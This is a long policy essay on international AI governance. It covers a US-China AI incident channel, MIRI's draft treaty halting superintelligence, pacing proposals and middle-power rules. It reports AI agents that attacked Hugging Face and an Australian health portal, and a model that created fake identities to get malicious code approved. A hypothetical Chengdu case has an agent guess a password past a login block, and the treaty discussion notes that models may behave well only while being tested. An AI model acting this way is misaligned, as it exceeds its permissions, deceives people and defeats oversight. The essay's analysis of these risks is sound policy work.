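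It is also unclear how much human involvement the understanding requires. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, and points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contains no limits on military systems. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, because governments leave things out of their summaries. But Beijing has not publicly accepted the commitment as he described it, whereas it published the nuclear commitment itself in 2024.

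Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them. Two months earlier, he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Both leaders have said they intend to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they would have another chance to negotiate the guardrails.

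### Why escaped agents changed the talks

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not agree to an incident channel until September. In between, the public learned that AI agents had carried out that break-in and breached the Australian health portal. It also learned, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

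These incidents gave the two governments a specific danger to warn each other about, since an AI system built in one country could now enter computers in another without any official ordering it to. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had much more. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent's list of possible topics for the talks also includes agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

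The timing does not prove that the incidents led to the channel. Prominent people in the industry were also calling for stricter rules in September, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that people in China increasingly doubted whether either government could contain AI. Still, without the summer's incidents, it is hard to explain why the two sides added a line for incidents rather than some other measure.

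### What a usable channel needs

A channel between governments for sharing news of AI incidents depends first on companies being required to report incidents to their own government. American rules are too slow for this. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, so a company might not have to report an AI agent that quietly entered a foreign network.

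Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 set shorter deadlines, giving operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious network incident and most other operators four. These duties fall on whoever runs the affected network, so Beijing would probably hear about a foreign agent in China sooner than about a Chinese agent abroad. In either country, the victim may report an incident before the developer does.

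The governments also have to decide what an incident is. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion using AI, or a market crash, according to The Straits Times. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. That distinction is useful afterwards, but a government may not know at first which it is facing. Governments could more easily define an incident by what investigators can see, such as an AI system operating in the other country's network without permission. A government could then send a warning without admitting fault or knowing the cause.

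The two sides also need a threshold for using the hotline, because people would soon stop paying attention if it reported every minor intrusion. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. But that harm may come hours after the agent gets in, when a warning is less useful. Two levels would work better. Technical staff could exchange short notices whenever an agent entered a sensitive network, and call in senior officials if it did serious damage.

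Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the value of a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Triolo suggests having it answered by dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Staff in a safety institution would understand the models, but they would also need the authority to make a company stop an AI agent and a direct line to the armed forces.

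Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A separate military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, for the fourth time according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Keeping the AI channel outside the armed forces might protect it from another dispute over Taiwan, but Beijing could suspend a civilian line just as easily.

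Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. A warning may reveal an unfixed software flaw, which the receiving government could use to attack others. The two sides could agree on a short standard form that includes the time, the internet addresses involved and whether the agent is still running, but leaves out model weights and detection methods. They would also need to promise not to publish each other's warnings or use them as evidence in a trade dispute, though each side could enforce that promise only by sending less the next time.

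### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose a technician at a hospital in Chengdu finds an unfamiliar administrator account one morning. The account was used all night to read the operating theatre schedule, and the booking system has stopped working. The hospital disconnects the system, postpones the day's operations and reports the intrusion. Investigators trace the traffic to an American cloud company. The speed of the commands suggests that an AI agent sent them, but investigators cannot tell from the commands whether a person ordered the intrusion.

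At noon in Chengdu, 11 p.m. in Washington, the Chinese office sends its American counterpart the time of entry, the addresses, a sample of the commands and a description of the harm. It asks who owns the agent, whether anyone is directing it and whether the Americans can stop it. It does not send patient records or explain how the technician found the account. The American duty officer has no answers yet but confirms receipt within minutes.

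The duty officer then calls the cloud company, which identifies the customer as an AI developer. The developer's engineers find that they had told an agent to collect information about medical prices, and that it guessed a password when a login page blocked it. They stop the agent and preserve the logs. Six hours after the first message, the American office tells Beijing that the agent belonged to a private company, that the office has found no sign of government involvement, and that the company stopped the agent at 5.40 p.m. Chengdu time. The office also lists the accounts the agent created and two other Chinese networks it had entered, and admits that it does not yet know whether the agent left anything running.

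Chinese investigators can check much of this, including whether the activity ended at 5.40 and whether the other two networks contain the accounts on the list. These checks cannot prove that nobody ordered the intrusion, because a spy agency that was caught could also stop its agent and blame a company. But such an agency would be reluctant to reveal two footholds that the Chinese had not yet found.

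A calculation shows why early warnings matter. Suppose that, before hearing from Washington, Chinese analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion like this is a deliberate attack. They also think the United States would falsely warn of an accident in 15 per cent of deliberate attacks. The table gives their revised estimate of the chance of an attack, with and without a warning from Washington.

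| | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Washington promptly reports 90 per cent of accidents | 7 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Washington promptly reports 30 per cent of accidents | 18 per cent | 34 per cent |

When a state reliably reports its accidents, a rival is more reassured by a warning and more alarmed if none comes. In the Chengdu case, the hospital found the agent before the developer did, so Beijing would start without a warning (the right-hand column). Chinese analysts would at first be more suspicious if Washington had an excellent reporting record than if it had a poor one. The American office therefore has to acknowledge Beijing's message at once and then send details that an attacker would not want to reveal. If only 2 per cent of attackers would reveal so much, and Washington would do so after 90 per cent of accidents, a full reply would lower Beijing's estimate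 of the chance that the incident was an attack from the original 30 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Other cases would be harder. Someone might have run an open-weight model on rented servers under a false name, leaving no developer to call. The hospital might belong to the Chinese army, which would be reluctant to tell Washington anything about its networks. Or the developer's lawyers, fearing a lawsuit, might advise it to say nothing, though a legal duty to report would help prevent this.

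### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that these agreements set no limits. Nothing the two governments have announced stops either of them from building anything, and TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Supporters would reply that the agreements are meant to prevent a different kind of disaster. An incident channel can keep an accident from turning into a conflict, even if both countries go on racing. It does much less about loss of control, because it is used only after an agent has escaped, and a prompt message would be little help if nobody could stop the agent.

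Exchanging testing methods could prevent some accidents. According to VOA, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim is for each country to discuss how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Each government could then improve its own rules without waiting for joint rules. However, Stafford and colleagues found that a small improvement in safety can lead both sides to use a technology they would otherwise have avoided.

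Other critics worry that a rival will learn something useful. In the Chengdu case, Beijing would find out what an American agent could do and how quickly Washington could trace it. American officials who already accuse China of stealing frontier AI will not want to volunteer more information, and Mehta mentions distillation as one of the issues blocking cooperation. But the hospital's computers would already contain much of the evidence. Bessent's offer also concerns best practices for testing, which are closer to Bucknall and colleagues' protocols than to the tests themselves. Governments should choose carefully what to share because of the risk of leakage, but that risk is a weak reason to withhold a warning from a country whose hospital the agent has already entered.

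More troublingly, talks may become a substitute for restraint, because leaders who can point to a dialogue may feel less pressure to do anything difficult. Trump announced the joint guardrails at the same briefing where he promised to keep pushing for more American data centres. Supporters answer that small agreements prepare the way for larger ones. Sisson expects no major breakthrough but says that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

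The record so far gives neither side much support. The 2024 nuclear statement led to no further AI agreement for eighteen months, and the quick progress of 2026 probably came more from that summer's incidents and the leaders' own politics than from anything agreed in Lima. But there is little sign that the talks displaced a stronger agreement, since Trump had ruled out negotiating limits before the September summit began.

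Small agreements might still make a larger one easier by building the mutual confidence that rivals in an assurance game need. Reporting one's own accidents is more convincing than a promise because it is embarrassing and may reveal weaknesses. After several years of such reports, China and the United States would know more about each other's honesty, but neither would know whether the other would stop a project that it expected to win the race.

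## The case for a treaty that limits or halts development

Supporters of a treaty want each government to promise not to build superintelligence and to let the other check that it is keeping its promise. Like Tegmark, they argue that a country gains nothing by being first to build a superintelligence it can't control, so Washington and Beijing share an interest in not building one.

MIRI's technical governance team, which criticised MAIM for drawing its red line too late, has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A model's behaviour depends on billions of weights set in training, not on rules engineers write line by line, and nobody can tell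 from the weights why it made a particular choice or what it would do in a new situation. Developers already struggle to stop models from lying to users and cheating on tasks. Scher and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only when systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

Some advocates of a halt consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI unacceptable, since governments guard against far smaller dangers in industries such as nuclear power. They think a halt has to cover the whole world, because they estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

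### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses for general readers. In Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI had this ability, so members would treat any unauthorised training above the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

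Under Article III, the coalition aims to include every state, but the United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

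Article IV limits training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only listed techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |

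DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the main limit is below the amount of compute developers had already used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Article V would require members to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into registered facilities within 120 days. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist could train a small model but would find it hard to train a forbidden one.

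Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a registered facility. The Council could cap annual production so that no member stockpiled chips for a sudden burst of AI development. Article VII provides for inspectors, cameras and sensors to monitor what the chips are doing, and members would have to switch off any chips that nobody could monitor.

Articles VIII and IX would require members to control or prohibit research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Each government would set up an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in both countries. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

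Article X protects whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member states. It also allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, and a government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's request. Article XI gives a member accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Article XII lets members take "protective actions" against a dangerous project, and Article XIII provides for tests of the medium-sized models that Article IV allows.

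The Council's obvious weakness is that it approves surprise inspections by consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block an American one. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's own intelligence services to make up for this. A refusal would also be informative, but the other government would have to decide alone how to respond.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. They also suggest having a single, globally monitored project ready to develop AI carefully.

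The draft would let members keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research by much. That assumption now looks weaker. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, but a treaty signed now would probably have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive checks.

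### Treaties with a trigger

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was close to MIRI's approach, with a worldwide moratorium above a set amount of compute. Other proposals would let most development continue until something went wrong. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which summarises a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a threshold above which developers could continue under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

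*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause some of its research if tests show that its model has sufficiently dangerous abilities. Other developers would be told so that they could pause too. The scheme has four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses to a legal duty. It places little burden on developers while their models pass the tests, but it depends on tests that catch a danger in time, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well until it is over.

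A treaty can be written to take effect only once enough states have joined. This suits an assurance game, in which a state's main fear is being the only one to hold back. If the limits bind nobody until the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries have all ratified them, each can sign without that fear. However, any one of them can prevent the treaty from taking effect, and racing remains legal in the meantime.

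Red lines forbid particular acts or abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 agreed on five. Governments could accept red lines more easily than a cap on compute, because most AI products are far from crossing them. But some red lines are hard to define precisely. For example, one of the five forbids AI to improve itself without human approval. If a model writes most of the code for its successor and an engineer approves it in batches, the developer has arguably followed that rule but given up much of the control it was meant to protect.

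Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact's first safeguard would keep people in control of AI systems and able to intervene. The other three concern openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. None of the four limits how capable a system may be.

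### Slowing instead of stopping

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that they said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research.

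The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for slowing down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a stop or a pause. This limited request made the letter easy to sign, but it is still notable that so many people in competing companies wanted a way to slow development. They turned to government because no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

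In January, Dario Amodei wrote that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian states would keep going. But in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets outside their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could build a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

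He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require an exemption from competition law. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China at one of four levels. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes levels rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

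Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is mainly about American law. It proposes five principles, including independently audited risk reports, testing, embedded evaluators and the speed limit. Under that limit, a new frontier model could not help develop later models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

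Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it limits how quickly models can help build their successors. If every model must wait 90 days before doing so, there can be at most four generations of these successors a year, however fast research becomes. A 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI research is fastest. It doesn't limit how much better each model is than the one before, and companies can keep using the older model while they wait.

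The table shows what the main proposals ask of each party.

| Proposal | Governments | Firms | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Ban large training runs, register chips, restrict research | Submit medium-sized runs for approval and admit inspectors | The same duties as the United States, with an equal veto |
| Treaty with safety institutes | Let the institutes order a pause | Accept audits above a compute threshold | The same duties, if it joins |
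| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Washington supports work on tools for slowing down | Nothing yet | Nothing specific |
| Amodei, September | Exempt safety agreements from competition law, tighten chip controls, approach China | Admit evaluators, agree limits on progress | One of four levels of agreement, up to a full pause |
| Amodei, November | Congress requires audits, evaluators and a waiting period | Keep new models out of AI research for 60 to 90 days | Three American bills to restrain it |

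Critics of the pacing proposals disagree about whether they go too far or not far enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam worries about the regulators instead, arguing that Amodei said nothing about keeping them honest and that costly rules would protect big companies from newcomers.

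Mowshowitz supports most of the November principles but doubts that audits would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country took part. If so, Amodei's disagreement with MIRI is largely about whether China would join and comply; otherwise, it is about whether careful companies can make superintelligence safe without stopping.

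### How much support a prohibition has

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition.

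A petition counts only people who chose to sign, so it cannot show how common their opinion is. The text also doesn't specify who would judge that a consensus existed or what a prohibition would cover. Someone could sign the petition and still object to a register of chips or a ban on research.

Surveys of researchers measure fear of AI more directly than support for a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at or attended leading AI conferences. Asked to suppose that AI could outperform people at every task, 38 per cent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Most did not, and a respondent who feared extinction might still have thought a treaty unworkable.

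### Better algorithms and stored chips

A limit on compute loses its force as researchers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous system would need D FLOP with today's methods, the limit is T, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the limit stops working after:

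years = log(D / T) / log(a)

Nobody knows the value of D, so the table compares three possible values with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. It does this first with progress at the recent rate, then at a rate of 1.3, which represents a research ban that works well but not perfectly.

| Compute a dangerous system would need today | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, at 3 times a year | At 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
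| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 | 9 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 | 26 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 10 | 44 |

Without limits on research, a halt meant to last decades might fail within ten years. The Technical Body could keep lowering the threshold, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress also comes in jumps, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. A new approach that needed few chips could defeat the treaty with little warning.

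If the limits ended, a country could use its existing chips to advance its AI very quickly. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, and a million could do it in 12 days. Years of further chip production would make the jump larger. They acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and the cap on production to limit the danger.

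If governments end the halt by agreement, they can raise the threshold in small steps and check for problems after each one. The risk is much greater if the treaty collapses, because every member would then have idle chips and a reason to use them before its rivals did. Governments therefore need to expect any treaty that leaves the chips in place to last.

### Policing research

The research ban could make the halt last, but it is also the hardest part for an open society to accept. Universities could not teach prohibited techniques, and foreign officials might question scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but cite precedents, including a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the guidelines that geneticists adopted in 1975 against certain dangerous experiments.

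Scher and colleagues also think the number of people to watch is manageable. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the group essential to frontier development numbers in the hundreds. Watching these people would help with large projects, which need both staff and chips. But about 8 million people use Hugging Face, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

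A government could misuse these powers against its own citizens, since a list of AI researchers and a monitor in every data centre would be useful to any secret police. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. Readers who think it is distant have less reason to accept the treaty, because its intrusion would be certain while the danger it is meant to prevent might never arise.

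### Whether enforcement would start a war

MIRI's coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans and a refusal to sell chips to states outside it. If those failed, Article XII of the treaty would let members act in self-defence under the United Nations Charter, including before an AI project succeeded. Critics can object that this might start the war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

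The danger of enforcement depends on who is breaking the rules. A small state outside the coalition would need thousands of specialised chips, and members make nearly all of them, so refusing to sell them would probably stop it long before anyone considered force. A nuclear power such as Russia could threaten retaliation against an attack on its data centres. Sanctions and covert sabotage would be safer, but they might not be enough.

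The hardest case is cheating by the United States or China. The Council needs consensus to declare a violation, so the accused government could use its seat to block one. The other government would then have to choose between accepting the project and trying to sabotage it, as under MAIM. It would be better placed to act than under MAIM, because the treaty would have set an early and fairly precise red line and the chips would be in known places where it could disable them. Those advantages also make a first strike easier, so each government would need confidence that the other would not invent a violation as a pretext.

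Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, and cites cases in which former enemies joined forces against an urgent common threat. On this view, the United States and China would direct their power against anyone else still trying to build superintelligence. That would make enforcement against others more credible, but would do little to settle a dispute between the two countries themselves.

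### The price of waiting

A halt would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up benefits, but they would keep existing models in use and allow specialised research in fields such as medicine. The loss would be whatever a far more capable system could do beyond those tools.

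Invented but reasonable numbers can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total, and that a treaty delayed this by 20 years. The delay would lead to 400 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the treaty would prevent more deaths among them than it caused only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. Counting future generations would make a much smaller reduction enough to justify the treaty.

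Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would therefore have to believe that the halt would remove at least half of it. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risk very small without a halt, in which case waiting 20 years would give up far too much for the little risk it removed. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for this belief. MIRI's position has a similar gap. A long halt helps only if researchers use it to solve alignment, but the treaty would forbid some of the work on general-purpose systems that they might learn from.

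### What would make each government sign

Scher and colleagues think leaders would sign a treaty if they understood the danger, but say that neither government did in mid-2025. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still said that the political will did not exist. They therefore suggest starting with measures that build confidence and openness, and adding limits as support grows. Trump has since rejected global rules on AI altogether.

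Washington would have to give up the future value of its lead. In return, it would get a Chinese promise to stop, a veto over every important decision, and the right to verify China's compliance itself. It would also have to restrain its own companies, which it has shown some ability to do. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and pressure from officials led OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. But delaying a release is much easier than stopping a company from training a model.

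Some Americans think the United States could slow down without waiting for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories progress partly by learning from American models, so they would have less to learn from if American development slowed. If that is right, the United States could slow down first at less risk than Scher and colleagues assume. It would also need a treaty less until China could advance on its own.

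Amodei asked China to consider a slowdown while asking Washington to deny it chips, and Beijing's reaction shows that it would refuse such terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". MIRI's draft offers China much more. China would have an equal share of control over the coalition, and members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, so China could buy hardware that American rules now keep from it. Washington could still veto sales of the machines that make the chips.

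China would have reason to bargain over when the limits begin. Both countries could keep their existing models but neither could train better ones, so any American lead at that point would become semi-permanent. China might want to wait until it had caught up, or demand access to the American models. The United States would want the opposite, and while the two negotiated, both would move closer to building the systems they were trying to forbid.

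Scher and colleagues propose using both rewards and pressure to bring in countries other than the two largest powers. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, while states that stayed out would lose access to the chips and might face sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once the two largest powers have done so. Those countries would, however, have to accept limits on their research set by a council on which they had no vote.

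## The case for multilateral rules and middle-power coalitions

Under MIRI's draft treaty, most of the world would have to follow rules set by the United States and China. Supporters of multilateral rules find this unfair and expect many countries to resist it. They want every country to have a say because an AI accident can hurt people who had no part in building the system, as when an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's health data portal. They also think governments are more likely to enforce rules they helped to write. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called global cooperation on AI "indispensable" in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

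Middle powers such as South Korea and Canada have no leading AI developer, but the leading developers elsewhere depend on them for memory chips, customers and scientists. Supporters of a middle-power coalition think these states could together win concessions that none could win alone.

Politicians often argue for multilateral rules and middle-power coalitions in the same speech, although the two lead to different strategies. Rules that need everyone's consent give the United States and China a veto, while a coalition meant to pressure them has to start without them.

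### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that governments could set up, each with a precedent in another field.

| Body | What it would do | A model for it | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on benefits and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research and political interference |
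| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | AI changes faster than standards, and states need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries | Sharing powerful AI can spread dangerous abilities |
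| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the compute and models they need for safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access to their models |

The commission would require the least from governments, but it would have less research to draw on than its climate counterpart. For one climate assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries used 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse in 2023, and Ho and colleagues warned that a panel with members from around the world might struggle to reach any scientific consensus.

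The governance organisation could check compliance in several ways. States might report on their own conduct, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO goes further by examining whether each country's aviation rules are good enough. Some observers want inspections of large data centres, which would be much harder to negotiate.

Ho and colleagues also argue that a small group of states could deal with urgent risks sooner, but that countries with no part in writing the rules might later refuse to join. They suggest offering these countries access to the Collaborative's AI, or to computing power, in return for accepting the rules.

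### Certifying countries

A state could also refuse to import AI from countries without adequate rules, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that ICAO has not certified. Robert Trager and colleagues developed this idea in detail in "International Governance of Civilian AI" (2023). An International AI Organisation would examine how each country regulates AI and certify countries rather than companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so that no country could join and keep trading with outsiders as before.

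If the organisation certified Canada and Germany but not the United States, a Canadian hospital could buy diagnostic software built on a German model but not on an American one, however careful the American company had been. This is hard on the company, but gives it a strong reason to ask Congress for better laws. The organisation also does not have to inspect every developer, because each government polices those in its own country.

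Developers would prefer to comply only if losing sales to members would cost them more than meeting the standard. If compliance would cost American developers 15 per cent of their revenue, members would have to buy more than 15 per cent of what they sell. A coalition that included the European Union might buy that much, while a handful of small states would not. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide its rivalry with China would not change course over lost sales of this size. Certification is therefore better suited to restraining companies than a state seeking dominance. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

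Coalition members would also find a certification rule difficult to enforce at the border. A car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Members could more easily block paid services, since a company that sells access to its model needs contracts and customers.

Members would first have to agree on a standard, and their laws differ most on the dangers most relevant to frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions in the rules it examines, concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice. Older laws already forbid the underlying conduct, so governments only have to extend them to AI. Bans on AI with particular capabilities have no older laws to build on, and only a handful of jurisdictions have many of these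 bans. Middle powers could probably certify each other on child protection long before they agreed on a rule about self-improving AI.

### What the summits produced

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023.

| Summit | Main result | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's capabilities and risks | No major AI power |
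| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, backed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, backed a voluntary declaration | No major AI power |

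The Seoul commitments were the most specific. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, each company promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded it. The signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. But each company set its own limits, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promise.

In Paris, Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*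 (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a wider turn that year from safety towards growth and competition. The G7 leaders' statement on AI that June was mostly about prosperity and getting more businesses and governments to use the technology.

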